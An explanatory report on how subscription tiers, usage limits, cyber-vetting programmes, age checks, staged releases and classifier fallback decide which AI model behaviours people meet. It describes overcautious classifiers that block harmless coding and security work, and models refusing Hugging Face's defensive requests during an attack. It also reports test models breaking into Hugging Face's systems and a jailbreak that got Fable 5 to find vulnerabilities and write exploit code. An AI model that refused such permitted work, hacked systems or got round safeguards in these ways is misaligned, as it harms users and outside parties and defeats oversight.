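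Google briefly promised free users "our Flash-Lite model" on its plan page, but now offers them "Auto model selection", while Plus subscribers get Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Google doesn't say there which models the automatic selection chooses from. A free Gemini user who asked a hard question each month from September to December could therefore have got answers from an advanced reasoning model, then from the smallest model, then from whichever model Google's software picked.

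### How limits work

Most providers now limit how much computing a subscriber uses, rather than applying a simpler limit on the number of messages. Google made this change for adults on 17 May 2026. How much of the allowance a request uses depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features involved and the length of the chat. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly cap. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes the same two limits for that plan, plus a separate weekly limit for Fable. The five-hour limit spreads demand over the day, and the weekly limit caps how much a subscriber can cost the company.

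If a plan limits computing, people with long chats reach the limit sooner, because the model processes the whole conversation again to write each reply. Suppose every exchange adds 500 tokens. A chat of ten exchanges requires the model to process 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 27,500 tokens, and ten such chats require 275,000. One chat of 100 exchanges requires 2,525,000, about nine times as many for the same number of messages. Providers can reduce this gap, but not eliminate it, by storing and reusing some of the work.

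The choice of model affects usage limits even more. In Work and Codex, OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages in five hours with GPT-6 Astra, 15 to 150 with GPT-6 Sol, and 350 to 3,000 with GPT-6 Luna. The ranges are wide because tasks differ, but at both ends subscribers can send about 70 times as many messages with Luna, the small model, as with Astra, the large one.

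Plans also differ in what happens when a user reaches a limit. A free ChatGPT user who has created too many images has to wait. Google and Anthropic sell credits that let people continue and pay per use. In the spring, Gemini users who ran out of the Thinking or Pro model could continue with the Fast model in the same chat, and ChatGPT may also switch to another model when a subscriber uses up a reasoning allowance. On Claude's Max plan, a subscriber who reaches the Fable limit has to choose between paying for credits and switching to another model, so they know when the model changes.

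Providers often change their plans and limits. On 29 October OpenAI doubled the Work and Codex allowance on its $100 and $500 Pro plans and cancelled a cut it had announced a month earlier for the $200 plan. Google warns that when capacity is short, it may tighten limits first for people without a Pro or Ultra plan.

### Why limits filter behaviour

Usage limits affect how often users encounter faults and also which faults can occur at all, because some need a long conversation or a long agent run to develop. Let h(k) be the rate of a behaviour at the k-th message of a conversation. The expected number of encounters in a conversation of L messages is h(1) + h(2) + … + h(L), and a limit that ends the conversation early removes the later terms.

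Suppose a model has a fault that never occurs in the first 40 messages of a chat, then occurs in 0.5% of replies. A free user whose limit ends the chat at 30 messages can't encounter it. A subscriber who continues to 100 messages with the same model gets 60 replies that could contain the fault, and has a 26% chance (1 − 0.995^60) of encountering it at least once. A tester with a free account would correctly report a rate of zero for that plan, but would be badly wrong to apply that rate to the subscription.

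This pattern should be stronger for agents. Most people on Plus won't encounter a mistake that appears only after several hours of continuous work, because they reach the five-hour limit first. OpenAI's Pro plans currently have no such limit in Work and Codex. The few people who encounter the mistake will therefore be paying at least $100 a month and will probably use agents in their jobs. Claude's free users can't hand off tasks, so they won't encounter this kind of mistake however often the agent makes it.

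A change in usage limits can expose people to behaviour the model already had. When OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats in August 2026, a message cap no longer restricted which behaviour they met, but the limit on each conversation's length still did. When a free chat reaches that limit, the user can start a new one or, if ChatGPT offers the option, upgrade to continue the same chat.

Short conversations also have drawbacks. ChatGPT may offer to carry a summary into a new chat, but OpenAI warns that the summary can leave out an earlier instruction. If a user mentioned a penicillin allergy at the start of a long chat about an infection, the summary could omit it. Google similarly warns that when material exceeds the context window, the answer may not take all of it into account. If a chat switches to a smaller model partway through, the weaker model may have to finish the hardest part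 of the problem.

### Fable 5's changing terms

Who has access to a model can change quickly, as it did with Claude Fable 5. A US export order interrupted access in June 2026. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The terms for individual subscribers changed as follows.

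| From | Claude Pro | Claude Max |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Included for a limited time | Included for a limited time |
| 12 June | Suspended | Suspended |
| 1 July | Included, for up to half the weekly limit | Included, for up to half the weekly limit |
| 20 July | Pay per use, after a one-time credit of $100 | Included, for up to half of a smaller weekly limit |
| December | Pay per use | Included, for up to half the weekly limit |

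Weekly limits fell by a third on 20 July because a period of bonus usage ended that day, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. Max subscribers kept access to Claude Fable 5 but could use it a third less than the week before. Pro subscribers effectively lost access, in The Decoder's judgement.

Anthropic originally planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions altogether. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) thought this was because of concern about computing capacity. He argued that competition, above all from GPT-5.6 Sol, had made the plan untenable, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. If he's right, Max subscribers continued to meet Fable 5's behaviour because a rival had released a competing model.

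The same terms now cover Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Max and Ultra plans and premium Team seats include all three. Pro subscribers and users with standard Team seats pay by use, apart from temporary offers after the launch of 5.2, and free users get none of them. Fable models use up the weekly limit faster than other Claude models. On Enterprise plans, Fable 5.2 is off at launch. Seven days later, unless an administrator has opted out, Anthropic adds it to every role that already has a Fable model and changes any default that is a Fable model to 5.2.

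These changes make it harder to track the model's faults over time. In early July, anyone with a paid individual plan could use Fable 5 at no extra cost. By August, most of its users were probably paying at least $100 a month or willing to pay extra for a particular task. A fall in complaints between the two months might mean that Anthropic had improved its safeguards, or only that the model had fewer, more experienced users.

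### Serving costs and advertising

Subscription tiers exist largely because every answer costs money to produce. A music service can add a listener for almost nothing, but an AI provider has to run its processors for each reply, and for longer if the model reasons first. The cost also varies by model. If OpenAI sets its usage allowances in line with cost, a message to GPT-6 Astra costs it roughly 70 times as much as one to GPT-6 Luna.

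At that ratio, a message on the invented service, with its 95 million free and 5 million paying users, might cost 0.02 cents on the small model and 1.4 cents on the large one. Free users' 950 million weekly messages would then cost $190,000 on the small model and $13.3 million on the large one. The second figure is more than half of the roughly $23 million a week that 5 million subscribers pay at $20 a month. OpenAI found that a heavy Plus user used seven times as much reasoning as the median one for the same fee, which explains why paid plans have caps and why companies sell plans above $20.

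A provider's second reason to limit the free plan is that fewer people will pay to upgrade if the free plan is better. Advertising changes this calculation because free users then bring in revenue. OpenAI shows ads on Free and has tested them on Go, but has said that Plus and the more expensive plans stay ad-free. By the end of August 2026, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), which mathematically models how advertising affects the quality and price of every plan.

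In their model, one company serves consumers who differ in a single respect, θ, which is how much they value quality and runs evenly from 0 to 1. The company knows the distribution but not any individual's θ. For each plan it chooses a quality q (which covers the model, the reasoning and the usage allowance), an amount of advertising α between 0 and 1, and a price T. A consumer's benefit is

U = θ × q × (1 − δα) − T

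where δ is the share of quality that full advertising destroys. Ads might steer a recommendation towards a sponsor, for example, or make people withhold personal details that the assistant needs. The company's profit from that consumer is

T + λqα + r(α − α²/2) − q²/2

The last term is the cost of computing, which rises faster than quality. The term with r is the ad revenue that doesn't depend on quality. The term with λ is the extra ad revenue from better service, for instance because a capable model can identify what the user wants to buy.

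Without ads, the most profitable quality is 2θ − 1 for the upper half of consumers and nothing for the lower half. The lower half would pay for a modest service, but offering one at a low price would tempt richer customers to switch down, and the company would lose more from them than it gained from the lower half. With ads, the market divides into four groups. The shares below follow from the paper's formulas, using values from one of Ji and colleagues' illustrations (δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2, r = 0.15).

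| Consumers, by how much they value quality | Ads | Quality supplied, compared with a market without ads | Benefit to the consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Full | None in either case | Unchanged |
| Next 42% | Full | Higher | Higher |
| Next 18% | Some | Lower | Lower |
| Top 15% | None | The same | Lower, because the price rises |

The group that gains includes people who would otherwise have had no useful service. Each improvement in the quality of their service also raises advertising income, which outweighs the risk that subscribers will switch to a cheaper plan. People in the middle group value the service more, and ads spoil part of that value, so the company earns less from improving the service and supplies lower quality.

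People in the top group see no ads and get the same service they would have had anyway. But the plan below theirs has become worse, so switching down is less attractive and the company can charge them more. With the values above, a consumer at θ = 0.9 pays about 7% more.

Ji and colleagues also examined a legal limit on the amount of advertising. In one example with very intrusive ads (δ = 0.9), consumers' total benefit is 0.032 without a limit, 0.042 under a complete ban and 0.049 when the limit is 78% of the maximum. The moderate limit does best in this example because it reduces the damage from ads but leaves some of the income that pays for quality. But the result depends on the numbers used. Whenever some consumers get no useful service, as in the table above, introducing a slight limit in an unrestricted market makes consumers as a whole worse off.

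Among real plans, ChatGPT Go, which costs money and may still carry ads, resembles the middle group. OpenAI gives Go and Free the same chat model, so any difference in quality between them lies in limits and memory. The prediction about prices is harder to test, because costs and capabilities change at the same time. The economic model also assumes a monopoly, while Willison's account of Fable 5 suggests that competition can force a company to include more than it planned. OpenAI maintains that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, which would rule out one of the two kinds of damage but not the other, users' reluctance to share details. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said they'd be less willing to use personalisation once advertising arrived.

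### Tests of free and paid versions

To find out whether people on a cheaper plan meet more harmful behaviour, researchers have to put the same prompts to each version, because a single quality score can't show this. Shen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, using prompts that someone losing touch with reality might write. The study appeared in JAMA Psychiatry in March 2026, but its data come from 28 and 29 August 2025.

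The researchers wrote 79 prompts that a person with psychosis might send to ChatGPT, based on five kinds of symptom from a standard clinical interview: delusions (16 prompts), suspiciousness (17), grandiose ideas (15), hallucinations (15) and disorganised communication (16). For each prompt, they wrote a control of similar length, structure and content without the psychotic element. They put all 158 prompts to three versions of ChatGPT and collected 474 responses. The versions were GPT-5 Auto, the default for subscribers at the time; GPT-4o, the previous paid default; and "Free", which meant ChatGPT without a subscription or an account.

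Two clinicians rated every response blind, as completely appropriate (0), somewhat appropriate (1) or completely inappropriate (2). When their ratings differed by one point, Shen and colleagues used the more favourable one, so the results are more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

The findings are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a worse rating on psychotic prompts with the odds on control prompts. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Shen and colleagues calculated the ratios in two ways. The primary, across-version analysis covers the versions together and tests whether the gap between psychotic and control prompts differs among them. The within-version analysis takes each version alone. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

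| Version | Across-version odds ratio | Within-version odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Free" (no account) | 25.84 (12.45 to 53.66) | 43.37 (18.44 to 112.80) |
| GPT-4o | – | 14.15 (6.12 to 37.23) |
| GPT-5 Auto | 8.53 (3.05 to 23.84) | 9.08 (4.24 to 21.02) |

The figure of 26 is an odds ratio comparing psychotic with control prompts on free ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how much worse the free version was than the paid one. It also doesn't mean that inappropriate answers were 26 times as common. If 5% of the answers to control prompts were inappropriate (an invented figure), the share for psychotic prompts would be about 58%, which is nearly 12 times as high.

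The interaction term of 0.33 (0.16 to 0.68), rather than the 26, compares the free and paid versions. The odds ratio between psychotic and control prompts was a third as large with GPT-5 Auto as with "Free". If the two versions handled control prompts equally well, the odds of a worse answer to a psychotic prompt were about three times as high on the free version (roughly 1.5 to 6), which is a substantial difference but much smaller than 26. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reported the within-version figures of 43 and 9, which can't be compared with the 26 because they come from the other analysis.

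The difference may also have less to do with payment than the labels suggest. In August 2025, subscribers and people with free accounts both had GPT-5 and its router by default, but OpenAI didn't move signed-out users to GPT-5 Instant until October. So the study probably compared an older model with a newer one, and someone signed in to a free account might have had answers much like a subscriber's until they reached a usage limit. The result still measures what someone in crisis would have met that month if they had opened ChatGPT without logging in.

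The study has other limits as an estimate of exposure. Each test was a single prompt and a single response, whereas the worrying cases in the press involved people who used ChatGPT while symptoms emerged or worsened. The researchers wrote the prompts, so the results don't measure how often real users send such messages. Companies have since replaced these models, and OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress in October 2025. Still, Shen and colleagues judged the rate of poor answers unacceptable by clinical or public health standards for all three versions.

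Paying users did not always get the safer behaviour. GPT-4o, which some subscribers had insisted on keeping because they liked its manner, had a higher odds ratio than GPT-5 Auto, although the intervals overlap widely. A year later, OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, a paid model, were also mixed. It made fewer factual errors than the free model but did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, though OpenAI saw no such decline in live use.

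The most expensive models can also be the most restricted. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately set the safeguard classifiers to block many harmless cybersecurity requests, using a wider safety margin than for any earlier model. The classifier it added before the model's return in July flagged harmless requests even more often during routine coding and debugging. A programmer who paid $100 a month for Max met these mistaken blocks, but free users didn't because they couldn't select Fable 5.

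## Access by vetting, age and country

Anthropic and OpenAI relax their restrictions on security work only for people and organisations they have vetted. A programmer can't remove these restrictions by buying a more expensive plan, and OpenAI warns that no contract or purchase guarantees approval. Other rules depend on a user's age or country. In the exposure formula, all these rules determine a person's group, and for some groups they reduce a configuration's share of messages to zero.

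### How vetting works

Vetted access grew quickly in 2026 because models had become good at hacking. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it was giving an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use), including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had comparable tools, and it had no plans to offer this model to everyone.

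*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project on 2 June. The company estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. A week later the partners got a successor model, Mythos 5.

At first Anthropic largely picked the participants itself. Since 6 October, security workers have applied for the newest Mythos models through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Glasswing members moved to the highest tier.

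| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits a flaw | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 | None |

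An independent researcher who looks for bugs in return for rewards needs a paid plan and can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic asks for a physical government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, and a description of the work. Under an earlier version of the programme, Claude blocked one researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved them three hours later, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). That was a single case, and the newsletter suggested that approval depended on public work, such as published write-ups and conference talks, which a beginner wouldn't have.

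A firm that clients pay to attack their systems has to show much more to get Red Team Access. It needs an accreditation, a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability, or similar proof in its own name. A smaller firm without these can offer a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference or report. Every applicant for this tier must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use, since anyone who broke into an approved account would get the same capabilities. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government.

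Approval gives these users access to Mythos and loosens the cyber safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and election interference in every tier, and its safeguards in other fields, such as biology, don't change. The safeguards still block some permitted work by mistake.

In return, users accept closer monitoring. Anthropic keeps their data by default, and its staff can review exchanges that automated systems flag. Organisations with an exemption can use zero data retention for internal work. Approved users can't pass access on to their customers without separate approval. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

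OpenAI's programme developed similarly. In June 2026, OpenAI's help pages listed three levels of Trusted Access for Cyber: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers. Individual adults can apply for Daybreak Blue, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which adds the specialised Cyber models. OpenAI considers applicants' identity, their intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion probably favours established firms.

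OpenAI's Blue approval unlocks less on stronger models. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but on GPT-6 Astra it does so only within an organisation that also has Red, and on GPT-6.2 Astra it has no effect. Approved users still get the standard safeguards until an administrator enables Daybreak and the user turns it on for a request, so counting approved users would overstate how many people meet the less restricted behaviour.

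### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also used its list of vetted organisations to decide who got GPT-6 Astra first. Its own staff had seen the model's hacking ability weeks earlier. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances. It could not rule out a "critical" level of risk under its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that ties its precautions to a model's capabilities. It confirmed that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

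*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a small group of "alpha testers" would get these features in full. The group included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to watch how the model performed with this group and then extend the features through Daybreak Blue. By late November it had extended them only to Blue users in organisations that also had Red.

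The rest of the model reached customers over a few days. On 3 September OpenAI released it to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Business and Pro customers began to get it the next day (Hall, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). By 7 September it was available in Work and Codex on every paid plan from Plus upwards. Pro subscribers were used to getting new models on launch day, and many had complained about the delay. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that OpenAI reset their usage limits as compensation.

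OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the free plan. Free users waited another five weeks for the smaller GPT-6 Luna, and in early December they still didn't have Astra in chat.

| Who | Mythos-class Claude models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Weeks before 7 April 2026 | By early August 2026 |
| First selected outsiders | "Several weeks" before 7 April | Announced 1 September |
| More vetted organisations | From 7 April; about 150 more from 2 June | 3 September |
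| Paying subscribers | 9 June, as Fable 5 | 4 to 7 September |
| Free users | Not offered | Not offered in chat |

Staff therefore used Astra about a month before most subscribers did. Partners had the first Mythos-class model nine weeks before subscribers, plus the "several weeks" of use before the announcement. Subscribers also got a more cautious product than partners did. In one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). A ChatGPT or Codex user could review the flagged action, but a task sent through the API would stop.

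People who aren't users can encounter a model's behaviour even earlier. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test and learned of the attack only a week later. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had never released the other and has since deactivated it, so Hugging Face's engineers had to deal with a model that customers never had access to.

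### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays, which press reports partly confused with one another. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Separately, Amodei said it had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models. This second delay has no fixed length. The six weeks apply to training, although *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as a delay to a public release.

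Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Employees otherwise have the earliest and freest access. Even with the limit, some staff still use a model that the public can't, and their head start grows for as long as the pause lasts.

### The June 2026 suspension

The US government had already overridden Anthropic's release schedule once that year. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Three days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using either, inside or outside the United States.

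The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and a large investor in Anthropic. It told Anthropic first, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then discussed the issue with US officials on the day of the order, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Jassy had raised concerns about advanced models in general.

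Anthropic tested the jailbreak and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. If these results are right, the order removed a capability that anyone could still get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, but outsiders could repeat the comparison with other public models. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

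The order was hard to apply because online services usually check a user's location, and an internet address does not show citizenship. A French engineer in California and an American in the next office would look the same. Anthropic cut off foreigners and Americans alike, including the American security teams that Mythos 5 was meant to help. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration among cybersecurity and technology customers.

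Access returned in stages too. After the government gave approval on 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. For a consumer app, that would mean checking the passports of millions of people who only want ordinary help. The Cyber Verification Program has far fewer applicants, and they are already asked for identity documents.

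### Supported countries and delayed features

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of countries where they offer their services, and both have long left out China and Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by entities in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate.

Some features arrive late even in supported countries. Google opened its chatbot Bard, now Gemini, in about 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't bring it to the European Union until July. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 and brought it to the EU and the UK at the end of February 2025. It also initially withheld dots from Pro users in much of Europe.

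Releasing a feature later in some countries can protect users there, because the company may have fixed its worst early faults by then. But those fixes depend on the problems early users report, which reflect what those users happened to ask. If nobody in Poland can use a feature in its first two months, the company learns little about how it fails in Polish, and Polish users may meet those faults when it arrives.

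### Age rules

Age affects both what people can access and how a model answers them. Companies used to rely mainly on the birth date users entered. In January 2026, OpenAI began adding age prediction to ChatGPT's consumer plans. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and how usage changes over time. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings. Adults who are wrongly given these settings can restore full access by verifying their age with a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an identity-checking company.

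ChatGPT's teenage settings restrict graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off features such as voice and memory.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went further. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. They could still use creative features such as making stories and videos. OpenAI's approach lowers the rate of certain behaviours for teenagers who keep using the product, while Character.AI tries to prevent teenagers from encountering the behaviour at all. Both approaches depend on identifying teenagers correctly, for which Character.AI combined its own age model with checks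 by outside companies, including Persona.

There is little published evidence on how often age checks are wrong. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's age prediction had at one stage classified about 12% of minors as adults, though the system may have improved since. Estimating age from a selfie is also imprecise. In a 2024 test by the US standards agency NIST, the most accurate algorithm for estimating age from faces was off by an average of 3.1 years on visa photos, too much to reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

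Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18. If its system classifies 12% of the minors as adults and 3% of the adults as minors (the second figure is invented), 12,000 minors get the adult version and 27,000 adults get the version for minors. Almost a quarter of the users on the minors' version are then adults, even though the system classifies 97% of adults correctly. A stricter threshold would catch more minors but misclassify more adults.

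A company that estimates users' ages will hear mainly about adults mistaken for minors, because those adults have a reason to complain and to prove their age. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult usually has no reason to report it, so complaints alone would make almost any system look too strict.

### The dispute over staged and wide access

Vetting, staging and pauses all assume that a delay gives defenders time. Glasswing offers the best evidence so far. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical, according to *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck. The head start is also temporary. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models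 within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards.

The head start also goes to only some defenders. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, at a time when about 200 organisations had Mythos. A restriction meant to help defenders can leave the others without help during an attack. When Hugging Face was attacked by OpenAI's models, it tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, so it turned to an open-weight Chinese model.

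Supporters of restriction can answer that vetting exists for this purpose, and that it's now much faster and open to individuals. In August Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers (ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026)). The argument for vetting is reasonable for organisations that apply in advance. But vetting helps less in an emergency, when two days is a long time, and it doesn't help people who don't know they'll need access. OpenAI accepts that limiting Astra prevents some legitimate defensive work and considers this better than making attackers more effective.

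A second argument for delay is that developers need time to improve safeguards. Anthropic used the two months after April to prepare a public version, and in the month before the launch it doubled the staff working on safeguards. The Amazon jailbreak still appeared within three days, though by Anthropic's account it exposed no capability that weaker models lacked. The November pause suggests that safeguards need continued work, since classifiers that were good enough for one model were not good enough for its successors.

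OpenAI has long argued the opposite, under the name "iterative deployment". In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it said that releasing successively more powerful systems gives people and institutions time to understand them and adapt, and lets the company learn from real use. A simple calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose 50 partner organisations each have 100 people who send a model 100 requests a week for nine weeks, which comes to 4.5 million requests. A fault that occurs once in 10 million requests has a 36% chance of appearing at least once. On the invented service described earlier, which handles 1.2 billion messages a week, the same fault would appear about 120 times in the first week. Security engineers also ask about code, so they are unlikely to discover how a model responds to a lonely teenager or a patient who has misread a prescription.

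But those 120 encounters happen to real people. That is an acceptable way to learn about a fault if the result is a wrong date in an essay. It would be unacceptable if each encounter gave someone working code to attack a hospital, and the company couldn't take the code back. How far to restrict access therefore depends on the harm, and the two sides disagree less than they seem to. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic put one model into wide use and restricted mainly its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI did much the same with Astra. Plus subscribers got Astra only a few days after security customers did, which was probably too little time to find and fix a serious fault, so the lasting protection came from the restrictions on its cyber functions.

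Critics also object that restriction favours insiders. Glasswing's first partners included several of the world's largest technology companies and its biggest bank, which could secure their products months before smaller competitors. AI developers themselves gain more, because they can use an unreleased model to build the next one. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic covertly limited its usefulness for AI research, though presumably not for its own researchers. It dropped the policy a day later, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

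The companies reply that they chose partners whose software everyone depends on, so a patch to a browser or an operating system protects people who have never heard of Glasswing. This is a good answer about security, but it doesn't address research. For research, Anthropic plans to test a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop others. That is short compared with the legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed for significantly more powerful models.

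The hardest objection to restricted access is that few people can check what a company claims about its model. After the Amazon report, outsiders could run the same prompts on Fable 5 and weaker models, but almost none could do so with Mythos Preview. Amodei has conceded part of the point. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but he says "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). His answer is to embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as organisations doing this at Anthropic. They can see far more than a subscriber can, including models that nobody outside has used, but the public benefits only if they are free to publish findings the company would rather leave out.

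## Rerouting single requests to another model

Vetting determines in advance what a person can ask of a model. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict individual requests during a conversation by sending those that look risky to a different model. Users don't choose this rerouting, so a subscriber who has selected the best model on their plan may still get some answers from another one.

### How fallback works in Claude Fable 5

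The safeguards that distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5 include classifiers. At launch, these checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic reported from early data that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and it considered Fable 5's performance in the rest effectively the same as that of Mythos 5.

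Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The results from both determine whether the conversation is blocked. This presumably saves computing, because only a minority of requests need the second, more computationally intensive check.

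The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that content the user didn't type can trigger a block. A programmer who asks Claude to tidy up a folder of code might be switched from Fable 5 to another model because the folder contains an old security test.

After a switch in Claude's apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. If a classifier flags the tenth message of a 50-message conversation, Opus writes 41 of the 50 replies. A user who returns to Fable may soon trigger another switch, because the original request is still part of the conversation. The share of sessions with a fallback therefore doesn't measure the share of answers from the weaker model. It also doesn't measure the share of people affected. At a rate of 5% per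 session, and assuming sessions are independent, someone who starts 20 sessions a week would have a 64% chance of at least one fallback that week (1 − 0.95^20).

In the exposure formula, fallback moves messages from one configuration to another. In its risk assessment, Anthropic treats Fable's behaviour as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. The mixture is uneven across subjects because at launch Opus 4.8 answered most of the questions about pathogens and hacking. Any faults Opus 4.8 had on those subjects reached people who thought of themselves as Fable users.

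### The safety margin

A classifier can't establish from the text of a request who wrote it or why. In medicine, the same work can serve good or bad ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to explain why dangerous and beneficial research are hard to tell apart. To develop the drug, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

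Anthropic responded by letting a request through only if it looked clearly safe. It uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway. In July 2026 it published the categories it uses for cybersecurity.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, theft of data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block |
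| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

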